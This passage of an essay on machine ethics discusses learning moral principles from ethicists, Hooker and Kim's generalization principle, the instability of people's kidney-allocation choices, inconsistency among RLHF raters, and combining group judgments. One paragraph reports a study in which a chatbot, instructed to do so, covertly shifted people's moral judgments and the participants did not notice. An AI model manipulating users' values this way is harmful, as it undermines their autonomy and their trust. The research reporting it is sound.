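The program learned the principle from a similar dilemma, in which a health-care worker must either accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind. The scale allowed 18 versions of this dilemma. The Andersons gave the program the correct answers to four of them, and the principle it learned also gave the correct answers to the other 14. According to the principle, the worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do him any harm or deprive him of a great deal of good. In the reminder system, notifying the overseer takes the place of trying again. The patient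 with the pill made up his own mind and loses only a little comfort, so the system does not notify the overseer.

Once the scores are entered, the system can't be inconsistent in the ways people are. It treats any two cases with the same scores alike, and the order of the cases doesn't matter. If ethicists see a difference between two cases with the same scores, the Andersons can add a duty or make the scale finer.

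But "correct" here means matching the consensus of ethicists. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the Andersons, describes how they drew the principle from intuitions about particular cases and then tested it on further cases. They think its success supports Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. Ethicists also judge how far each option satisfies or violates a duty. If they all overrate autonomy, the program will learn to overrate it too and still pass the test on the other 14 cases.

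Susan Anderson prefers applied ethicists to the general public because of their expertise. She and her husband long held that machines should not act on their own in matters of life and death, where even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the considerations. She has since made an exception for driverless cars because she expects them to kill fewer people than human drivers do, and thinks the public might accept them if it had a say in what they do when someone is bound to die. She uses public opinion only to judge what people will accept, so her argument can hold even if the majority is wrong about whom a car should hit.

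### Hooker and Kim's objections

Hooker and Kim agree with the Andersons that machines need principles, but object to getting them from intuitions, which they consider unreliable even in professionals. They also think it makes little sense to design machines, such as driverless cars, to avoid human error and then copy human judgment into them. The example is weak, since human drivers mostly crash because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone, and that has no bearing on the quality of their moral judgments.

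Another objection is that the Andersons' method offers no guidance where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such decisions, but a machine may face a situation where doing nothing is also a choice. In the interview, Michael Anderson says that if duties are very closely matched, the machine should pick either option when time runs out. That would at least prevent deadlock, though two identical robots might then treat two identical patients differently. This is a fault only if one of the options was better, as in the case of the swimmer who can save only one of two strangers.

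Hooker and Kim also object to the scores. Suppose a company gives false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison, because this will raise the share price and benefit 10,000 shareholders by one point each. To condemn this, they argue, the system would have to score violating her autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. They see no reason why her autonomy should matter more when more people stand to gain from violating it.

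They are right that the scores don't explain why autonomy matters. But the example assumes that the system adds up benefits across people, and the reminder system doesn't. Its principle could in theory forbid framing the manager, however large the benefit. The example also relies on intuition, because it counts against the Andersons only if readers are sure that nobody should jail an innocent woman to raise a share price.

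### The stolen watch

Hooker and Kim want to derive principles from what it means to act for a reason. They describe an action as a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Their example is a customer who sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras, and steals one. The argument against him goes like this:

1. He has two reasons for stealing the watch: he would like a new one, and he can get away with it.
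2. Whether reasons justify an act does not depend on who has them, so he must accept that these reasons justify stealing for everyone who has them.
3. Plenty of other customers would like a new watch and could get away with stealing one.
4. If they all did, the shop would lock up the watches and install a security system.
5. Then he could not get away with it, and one of his two reasons would no longer apply.

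He can't rationally believe that his reasons are consistent with everyone's acting on them, so his plan is unethical. This is the generalization principle. In their notation, person *a*'s plan to do *A* for reasons *C* passes only if

◇P[ C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) ]

The part in square brackets means that the reasons apply to *a*, that *a* does the act, and that everyone to whom the reasons apply does it too. P means that all this is physically possible, and ◇ means that *a* can rationally believe it is.

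None of the five steps relies on anyone's intuition about theft. The fourth is a prediction about shopkeepers, which evidence could confirm or refute. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose that machines learn from data whether such predictions are true. People's values then enter the argument as facts about what people will do, but do not determine what is right. The three authors do not defend the principles themselves in the paper, and refer readers to the philosophical literature for the arguments.

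The generalization principle is one of three tests. A plan must also respect autonomy, which means it must not interfere with other people's plans. Among the plans that pass both tests, the agent must choose one that he can rationally believe does the most good. Kim and colleagues call the framework ecumenical because it draws on several ethical traditions. It could answer the first line of the reply, since a designer who uses it doesn't have to choose a single theory.

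She still has to take sides. Consequentialists will object that the good an act does counts only after the other two tests have ruled out some of the options. The autonomy test forbids pushing the man off the footbridge, because killing a man interferes with all his plans. It seems to forbid throwing the switch for the same reason, though only 13 percent of the philosophers in the survey opposed that. Hooker and Kim can accept this result, but few will agree with them. Changing the test to avoid it would mean adjusting a principle to fit an intuition.

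Their treatment of the patient and his pill raises the same issue. They deny that notifying the overseer violates his autonomy. He would prefer that nobody told the overseer, but a preference is not a plan of action, and notifying doesn't stop him from doing anything he planned to do. If it took away privileges he meant to use, it could violate his autonomy, unless he had agreed to that arrangement beforehand. Since they assume that notifying does more good, their tests favour it, the opposite of the answer the Andersons took from the ethicists. Hooker and Kim think this illustrates the risk of relying on intuition. A patient who thinks that the pills he takes are his own business may conclude instead that they have defined autonomy too narrowly. They also don't analyse the idea of interference, because they consider it clear enough for practical purposes, although their whole verdict depends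 on it.

### Who says what the reasons were

The generalization principle applies to descriptions of reasons, so almost any plan can pass if its reason is described cleverly. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss and turns on the siren to get through the traffic. If his reason is "I am late for an appointment with my boss and the traffic is heavy", his plan passes, because so few ambulance drivers are ever in that position that the city would not crack down even if all of them used the siren.

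They reply that this is probably not his real reason. If he would also use the siren when he was late to pick up his children from day care, his reason is that being on time is important. A plan based on that reason fails, because the city would soon notice if every ambulance driver used the siren whenever he was in a hurry. They therefore require a plan to state the agent's reasons as generally as possible while still describing them accurately.

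No one needs a moral intuition to discover what a person would do in other circumstances, because that is a fact about him. To that extent, their method does escape intuition. But a driver might sincerely think that appointments with his boss are special and would never use the siren for anything else. His narrow description is then accurate, so the plan passes the generalization test, and one of the other tests would have to rule it out. He must also have some view about why his boss matters and his children don't. If that view is just how things strike him, the argument includes an intuition as one of his reasons.

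For machines, the programmer is the agent, and Hooker and Kim accept that humans must identify the plans before anyone can test them. They say this calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact". Suppose a hospital's programmer writes a rule that lets a robot lie to patients over 80 who ask about their prognosis on a weekend. A colleague can ask whether the programmer would drop the weekend condition, which is a question of fact. If he says he wouldn't, she can only argue with him about whether weekends are relevant, which raises again the like-cases principle and the problem of which differences count.

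Hooker and Kim also use the ambulance to show why plans must be general. They point out that if narrow plans were allowed, misusing the siren would pass the test. They argue separately for the requirement on the grounds that a narrow plan usually misdescribes the driver's reasoning. Still, the example persuades because everyone already believes that he shouldn't use the siren.

### Whether experts judge more consistently

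The Andersons' method would be easier to defend if ethicists judged cases more consistently than other people. Hooker and Kim claim that ethicists don't, and cite a review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. The review is about whether ethicists behave as they say people should, and Hooker and Kim admit in a footnote that it does not cover studies of ethicists' intuitions. They argue that it is still relevant if people often use intuitions to guide their behaviour. That inference is shaky, because an ethicist who thinks it wrong to eat meat but orders a steak may have judged well and then given in to temptation.

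By then there was more direct evidence. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical cases in different orders. The order affected the verdicts of all three groups to a similar degree. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so starting from principles may not avoid framing effects. In their 2015 study, they made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issues were no less susceptible than the rest.

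Kim and colleagues cite both studies, along with a 2020 study of irrelevant options by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, and conclude that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias as anyone's. That conclusion now looks slightly too strong. In 2022, Horvath and Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and lay people for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but they sometimes did slightly better than the lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann did not think this advantage was enough to support the usual claim that philosophers' expertise protects their intuitions.

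The PhilPapers survey covers a longer period, because some philosophers answered it in both 2009 and 2020. For most questions, the balance of opinion among them barely moved. The largest shift was on the switch case, where the lead of throwing the switch over not throwing it shrank by about 12 points. More individuals may have changed their minds than these figures suggest, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds over those eleven years, such as Thomson's argument that a bystander should leave the switch alone, but the survey didn't record their reasons.

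It is hard to say how much of this applies to a patient who refuses a pill. Most of these experiments used puzzle cases, and the Andersons chose medical ethics because its specialists largely agree about such patients. Their system also follows one principle, so it acts consistently even if the experts' judgments change. But the experts' original answers had to be right, because the system learned from only four cases and a single wrong answer could have produced a different principle.

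### One principle, several readings

Picking a theory is also not enough to make a machine consistent. Arvan points out in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that a machine has to interpret a principle before applying it, and that ethicists who share a theory disagree about how to interpret it. They may use the same theory to defend opposite conclusions about torture or abortion.

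One of Kant's principles forbids treating a person merely as a means. Philosophers disagree about whether this requires that she actually consents, that she could consent, or that she would rationally agree from an impartial standpoint. If a hospital robot were deciding whether to take blood from an unconscious patient for a study, its decision could depend on which reading it followed. The patient has not consented, but she could, and it is unclear whether she would rationally agree.

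Utilitarianism also leaves basic questions open, although it seems more definite. A utilitarian has to decide whether to judge single acts or general rules, and whether well-being consists in pleasure, getting what one wants, getting what one would want if one were well informed, or a list of things, such as friendship and knowledge, that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These choices produce eight versions of the theory, and well-being still has to be measured. In the PhilPapers survey, 53 percent of those who answered the question about well-being favoured such a list, 19 percent the satisfaction of desires and 13 percent pleasure or other experiences.

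Arvan thinks designers face three bad options. If they fix one strict interpretation, the machine will apply it mechanically, even where most people would find the result inhuman. His example is the robot in the film *I, Robot* that rescues a man from a car crash and leaves a child to drown because the man's chance of survival is higher. If the designers let the machine choose among interpretations, it may choose one that permits something appalling. If it learns them from human behaviour, it will also learn people's failings. He proposes that machines should instead imitate how people settle the meaning of moral terms, by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another.

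The strict option would keep the machine consistent, so Arvan's argument doesn't refute the claim that a designer can gain consistency by choosing a theory. It does show that choosing a theory requires her to make many further choices. His objection to the robot in the film also relies on the audience's feeling that it should have saved the child. A designer deciding between eight versions of utilitarianism will probably use the same method, checking what each version implies about a few cases and rejecting those with implications she can't accept.

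## Training a system on moral judgments that change

To model one person's moral views, a designer can show her many pairs of options and ask which is right in each. Researchers often use kidney transplants for this because there are far more patients than kidneys, so somebody has to choose among the patients. Each question describes two patients by a few features, such as how many years of life each would gain, and asks who should get the only kidney. A program then looks for weights on those features that would produce her answers.

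### From choices to weights

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each patient a score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. The bigger the gap between the two scores, the more likely she is to choose the patient with the higher one:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = Σ β_F · (A_F − B_F)

ln is the natural logarithm, P(A) is the probability that she chooses patient A, A_F is A's value on feature F, and β_F is the weight she gives that feature. The sum covers all the features.

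Suppose her weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.4 for each dependent child and −0.3 for each alcoholic drink a day. Patient A would gain 15 years, has no children and has one drink a day. Patient B would gain 10 years, has two children and doesn't drink.

1. A would gain five more years than B, which adds 0.5.
2. A has two fewer children, which subtracts 0.8.
3. A has one more drink a day, which subtracts 0.3.
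4. The total is −0.6, so the odds of her choosing A are e^−0.6, or about 0.55 to 1. She has a 35 percent chance of choosing A and a 65 percent chance of choosing B.

In practice the program works backwards. It has her answers, and it searches for the weights that make those answers most probable.

Under the model, she would have about a 46 percent chance of giving two different answers if she saw this pair twice. Her answers would often vary on close calls, but almost never when one patient is far ahead. But the model assumes that her weights stay the same from the first question to the last, and that whatever made her waver on one question has no effect on the next.

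Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that moral psychology gives reasons to doubt both that people's weights are stable and that people simply add features up. Someone may think children matter more when the patient is young, which no fixed weight for children can capture. The model also cannot represent the doctor who ranked Ann, Ben and Carl in a circle, because three scores always have an order.

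### Ten sessions with the same patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how steady such choices are by showing people 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed data from the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions.

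The researchers intended three of the six repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. They counted a pair as controversial if less than 75 percent of answers favoured the same patient. In the second study, people departed from their usual answer no more than 1 percent of the time on the easy pairs and 12 to 14 percent of the time on the controversial ones. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited two years longer and could work 30 hours a week instead of 10. Only one pair in the first study turned out to be controversial, and people departed from their usual answer to it 10 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent for controversial cases, somewhat higher than these results. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered all six pairs the same way every time.

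Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair, departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual answers. Departures were more common when a person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

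Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether the weights themselves changed. They trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, compared with only slightly fewer, about 73 percent, for models of different people. Part of the disagreement probably arose because each model had only 60 answers to learn from. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89 percent of pairs.

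So about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement would have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent. The researchers take the other 9 as evidence that people changed how they decided. That may be right, but real people with fixed weights would waver over close calls, and the simulated people never did. Ordinary wavering could therefore explain some of the 9 points.

A program learns very little from a person's choice between two patients when one is better on every feature, because almost any sensible weights lead to the same choice. To learn how many years of life the person thinks a dependent child is worth, the program needs pairs in which one patient would live longer and the other has a dependent child. People waver on pairs like these, which is a problem for the designer.

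### Four hundred people and eight features

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of these who completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that came up twice in every session. The descriptions covered eight features:

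- number of dependent children
- years of life gained from the transplant
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- level of obesity
- hours of work per week after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. People who took more features into account were less consistent.

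This figure measures how often people depart from their usual answer, not how often they reverse a verdict between two occasions. Someone who departs from her usual answer at random 14 percent of the time has a 24 percent chance of giving different answers on any two occasions. In the sacrificial dilemmas described earlier, 14 percent of ratings switched sides within a week. If those changes were random, they would correspond to a departure rate of only about 8 percent, so the kidney choices may be less stable than a direct comparison of the two 14 percent figures suggests.

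The measure also makes people look more consistent than they are, because it treats whichever answer they gave most often as their usual one. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would, on average, seem to depart from their usual answer only 34 percent of the time.

Like Boerstler's team, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then divided the 404 people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. 147 people were in the more stable half on both, and 153 were in the less stable half on both.

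People with steadier answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 people kept using many features, and the weights they gave them changed a good deal between sessions.

The answers of those 153 people were also harder to predict. The researchers tried three programs: a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a neural network calculates the scores, an ordinary neural network, and GPT-2, a small, old language model. They trained the first two on each person separately and the third on everyone's answers. With the Bradley-Terry version, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147. With GPT-2, it was 5 points higher. GPT-2 did worse than the other two programs for every group.

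Higher error doesn't prove that a program learned the wrong weights, because the answers used to test it vary as well. If someone departs from her usual answer to a question 20 percent of the time, a program that always predicts her usual answer will still be wrong 20 percent of the time.

The pattern of the Bradley-Terry program's errors is a better sign of real change. For three of the four sessions on which the researchers trained it, the program made more errors about the 153 people as the number of questions since training grew. If people had only wavered randomly around fixed weights, the program would have been wrong just as often on the last day as on the first.

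### What asking again can and cannot fix

Suppose a nurse has a settled view about every pair of patients, but each of her answers independently has a 10 percent chance of differing from it.

1. Two answers to the same question differ if the first is wrong and the second right, or the reverse. The chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18 percent.
2. If she answers three times, exactly two answers are wrong with a chance of 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027.
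3. All three are wrong with a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.
4. The majority is therefore wrong 0.028, or 2.8 percent, of the time.

Asking her three times removes almost three-quarters of her errors, but it helps much less on questions where she wavers more, as the table shows (all figures are percentages).

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Two answers differ | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
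|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 32 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 48 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Asking people the same questions repeatedly demands a lot of them. Only 29 of the 82 people in Boerstler's second study answered all 600 questions, and only 132 of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks in *Moral Change or Noise?* completed five valid sessions. The people who finish may be more patient than the rest. The questions also have to be spaced out and disguised so that participants don't repeat answers they remember.

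The calculation fails if something pushes all her answers in the same direction. Suppose prejudice against obese patients makes her wrong about 10 percent of the pairs every time she sees them. Her answers never change, so she looks stable, but the majority of three answers is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as a single answer.

Survey designers can sometimes turn a constant bias into random variation. If people favour whichever patient is on the left, a survey that always puts the same patient there will keep producing the same error. If designers swap the patients' positions at random, the bias favours each patient half the time and can cancel out over repeated answers. But they can't remove a prejudice against obesity this way. To do that, somebody has to judge that obesity is irrelevant, as with the corrections discussed earlier.

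The calculation also fails when the person has no settled view. The last row of the table describes a nurse who is equally likely to choose either patient. If she answers three times, one patient will always have a majority, and a quarter of the time she will choose the same patient all three times. A designer who took three matching answers as proof of a firm conviction would often be wrong about her.

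Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this problem affects the training of chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the model to score well with that program. Developers usually assume that each rater has a preference to report.

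Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people weigh real considerations but form a preference on the spot, and would weigh the same considerations differently tomorrow.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of ratings used in this kind of research and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Using fewer raters would reverse some close majorities by chance alone, and the remaining raters weren't necessarily right. Removing inconsistent raters also excludes some people who waver over cases that really are close. Still, changes this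 large mean that a designer can't assume inconsistent answers will cancel out.

The paper recommends asking the same question at different times, in different words and in different orders, and trusting answers more when they stay the same across all three changes. It doesn't recommend discarding the other answers. Someone who chooses the first patient in 75 percent of settings may have a weak preference that a program can use, as long as her choices vary because of considerations that matter and not because of the screen layout.

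### Letting people leave it undecided

People might waver much less if they didn't have to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people 15 questions about who should get a kidney, with a third option, "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Another 60 people answered the same questions without that option. The first group chose the coin flip in about 30 percent of their answers (275 times).

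Treating the coin-toss answers as missing, or splitting each equally between the two patients, gives different results from making people choose. Among people who had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair received 83 percent of the votes. Among people who could also opt for a coin toss, the figure was 89 percent with the coin tosses left out and 77 percent with each counted as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from 83 percent were statistically significant. People who would prefer a coin toss evidently don't choose at random when they have to pick a patient.

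Two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people who have to choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to the patient who has three, but that most would rather flip a coin if they can. A program trained on the forced choices would learn that one extra drink a week is reason enough to deny a patient a kidney, although most of the people it learned from didn't think so.

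In a second experiment, the researchers gave each participant 40 pairs and tested five explanations for why people choose the coin. They expressed each explanation as a formula that gives the coin a score, which is compared with the scores for choosing either patient. The results cover the 106 people who used the coin at least once.

| Why someone might choose the coin | When the formula makes the coin more likely | People it fitted best |
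|---|---|---|
| The patients are too alike | Their scores are close | 29 |
| Both patients deserve the kidney | Both scores are high | 22 |
| The patients are too different | Their scores are far apart | 11 |
| Neither patient deserves it | Both scores are low | 8 |
| The considerations conflict | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

For the other 36 people, a general-purpose neural network or a simpler formula fitted best. The third row is odd, since few people would say they toss a coin because one patient is much more deserving, and it surprised the researchers too. They had only 20 answers to fit each person's formula and 20 to test it, so some of these matches may be accidental. But the results make it unlikely that everyone who chooses the coin means the same thing by it.

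An answer of "undecided" is hard to use because people can give it for different reasons. If a nurse choosing who gets a kidney thinks the patients are equally deserving, a lottery carries out her view. If she wants to avoid responsibility for somebody's death, a lottery lets her do that, but it doesn't reflect any judgment about who should live. The hospital has to give the kidney to someone in either case, and Boerstler and colleagues observe that the patients care about the outcome even if the person choosing is indifferent.

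It is also difficult to teach a program to predict when people will be undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that several language models released in 2024 and 2025 almost never chose to flip a coin when asked which patient should get a kidney. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people who had been offered the coin in McElfresh's second experiment, and tested them on those people's other ten answers. The models began to choose the coin, but over 60 percent of their coin tosses were for pairs where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the pairs where the person had chosen the coin.

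The best of the four predicted about 66 percent of answers when the coin was available and about 77 percent of a separate set of answers when it wasn't. A simple decision tree did about as well. A better language model might not improve much on these figures if people choose the coin partly at random.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

If a nurse changes her mind for a good reason, a program should follow her later answers and ignore the earlier ones. If she is only wavering, it should use all her answers. Methods exist for both situations, but a designer has to know which one applies.

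The order of the answers can help distinguish a change of mind from wavering. Three votes for patient A followed by three for patient B suggest a change of mind, while A, B, A, B, B, A suggests wavering. But if the nurse decided each answer by tossing a coin, she would still have about a one-in-six chance of switching exactly once. With hundreds of participants, many people who had no view at all would seem to have changed their minds.

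Even a clear trend can be ambiguous. The steadier participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* came to rely more on one feature as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their last answers are their best. But if they had just grown tired of reading about eight features, a designer should prefer the answers they gave while they were still paying attention. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

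The designer can check a stated reason against later answers. If the nurse says she realised she had been ignoring the waiting list, her later answers should give it more weight. If they don't, her explanation is probably wrong.

People's accounts of their own decisions are not very accurate, however. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted weights among people with the steadiest answers, who seemed to use few features but reported using more. The differences between groups were barely significant, but they are a reason not to simply replace people's choices with their explanations. Written reasons also take time to collect and interpret.

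A change of mind is especially troublesome for active learning, in which a program uses a person's earlier answers to pick the most informative next question. In their 2024 paper on the technique, Keswani and colleagues simulated people who changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. With five features, the better of two active-learning programs usually recovered and outperformed one that asked random questions. With ten features and a late or drastic change, both often did no better than the random one, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen questions to suit views the person no longer held.

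Some views are much steadier than verdicts on particular patients. For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI system should behave, and 92 percent agreed that their description still represented their preferences. That is a weaker test than asking them to write a new description, since people may be reluctant to disown their own words. A general statement is also easier to stand by than a choice between two patients, and it gives a program less guidance. For example, "Be fair to everyone" doesn't determine how many years on the waiting list should outweigh having a dependent child.

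Hidden persuasion can cause lasting changes in moral judgment, so a designer may not be able to trust a change just because it lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a neutral one. Their judgments moved in the direction the first chatbot argued for, whether stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The neutral conversations had no such effect. Participants didn't realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them.

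These changes weren't random, and a program that gave more weight to recent answers would have treated them as sincere changes of mind. Some may have been, since a chatbot can offer a good argument. To find out, a designer would have to read what the chatbot told people and decide whether it was a good reason to change a moral judgment.

She could also wait until people have seen the results of a decision before asking them to judge it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that people's immediate judgments of a chatbot's answers tend to reflect obvious qualities such as fluency, while later judgments can take into account what happened when people acted on the answers. A nurse who learns that a patient the program recommended never took his medication may have discovered something the program should have considered. But the nurse may also condemn a sensible decision only because it turned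 out badly, which is the problem of moral luck again.

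## Combining many people's judgments in one system

A hospital would probably want a system for decisions about kidney patients to reflect the judgments of its whole staff, or of the public, rather than one nurse's views. Deciding each question by majority vote, the obvious way to combine those judgments, can produce contradictory answers even if every member of the group is consistent.

Suppose a nurse told a patient's daughter about his diagnosis without asking him. Three colleagues review what the nurse did. They agree that it was wrong if and only if it harmed him and such harm was unjustified.

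| | Did it harm him? | Would such harm be unjustified? | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

All three reviewers apply the rule correctly. Eli thinks the daughter needed to know, and Fay thinks the patient lost nothing. But the majority view is that the nurse did unjustified harm but did nothing wrong, which contradicts the rule they all accept.

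List and Pettit (2002) give an example of an even sharper conflict in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so two of the three accept each one, yet all three vote against buying the guard.

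Such conflicts need not be rare. If each of the three reviewers were equally likely to give any of the four possible pairs of answers to the first two questions, a conflict would arise about 9 percent of the time. In a very large group answering the same way, it would arise about a quarter of the time. Real people don't answer at random, so these figures don't estimate how often such conflicts actually occur.

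### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. They considered any procedure that turns individual judgments into group judgments and meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of judgments that consistent people could hold.
- It treats all the people alike.
- It treats all the questions alike, so the group's answer to each one depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way every time.

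No such procedure can guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its other answers.

Two of the three reviewers accept "it harmed him", two accept "such harm would be unjustified", and two accept "it was not wrong". A procedure that treats all people alike and all questions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, as a rule that followed the minority would, the group has to say that the act was wrong although it did no harm and any harm would have been justified, which is also a contradiction.

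The reviewers can escape only by giving something up.

| What they could do | What it costs | Was the nurse wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two reasons and derive the verdict | They overrule the majority on the verdict | Yes |
| Vote only on the verdict | They have no agreed reasons for it | No |
| Let one person decide | The others have no say | It depends who decides |
| Require more than a two-thirds majority | They may have to leave questions open | No answer |

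The first method suits a machine that has to explain its verdicts, because they will follow from the reasons it gives. But somebody must decide which judgments count as the reasons. List and Pettit point out that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. If Fay is more certain that the nurse did nothing wrong than she is about either of the other questions, she could argue that the group should revise its view about harm.

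The large majority in the last row guarantees that the group's judgments are consistent. If more than two-thirds of the members accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member must accept all three. Since that person is consistent, the three statements must be consistent too. In general, a group voting on *k* questions needs majorities of more than (*k* − 1)/*k*. For 100 questions that is over 99 percent, so a group with many connected questions would hardly ever decide anything.

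People's views may also line up in a way that avoids the conflict. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes groups whose members can stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. If the number of people is odd, the person in the middle always agrees with the majority, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that person's. Dana, Eli and Fay can't be arranged this way. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but a designer who collects answers from strangers online can't count on it.

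### A vote among 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to build such a system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They avoided the problem by combining the weights people gave to different factors instead of combining their verdicts. Like the defenders of intuition-based design, they observed that ethicists have not agreed on principles a programmer could use, so they proposed deciding by a simulated public vote. They tried the idea on driverless cars, using data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged whom a car with failed brakes should kill.

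1. Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas per session and chose between two outcomes. The data contained about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people.
2. A program estimated each person's weights on 23 features, including whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 kinds, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs.
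3. The researchers averaged everyone's weights.
4. In an emergency, a car would use the average weights to score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score. It would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

The model of each person is close to the Bradley-Terry model used for kidney patients. The probability that someone chooses outcome X over outcome Z is

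P(X over Z) = Φ( β · (X − Z) )

Here β · (X − Z) is the same kind of weighted total as in that model, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn this total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50 percent, and a total of 1 gives 84 percent.

Because the system gives every outcome a single score, its rankings never run in a circle. Removing an outcome it would not have chosen also doesn't change its choice. Ordinary voting rules don't guarantee this. Suppose half of a group ranks five options A, B, C, D, E and the other half ranks them D, E, A, B, C. The Borda count, a common voting rule, gives four points to each voter's first choice, three to the second, and so on. For every pair of voters, one from each half, A gets six points and D gets five, so A wins. If B and C drop out, a first choice is worth two points and D beats A by three points to two, although neither B nor C was anybody's first choice.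 Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to rule out such reversals because a car would face many different sets of options.

The drawback is that the system can overrule a majority. Suppose two people lean slightly towards sparing one pedestrian, with a total of 0.2 each, and a third strongly prefers to spare another, with a total of 1.0. The average favours the second pedestrian by 0.2, so the third person gets her way. In this model, a high total means that someone would make the same choice nearly every time. People who waver therefore have less influence than people who follow a rigid rule, such as always saving the young. A designer might welcome this if wavering is a sign of carelessness, but people also waver because they can see both sides.

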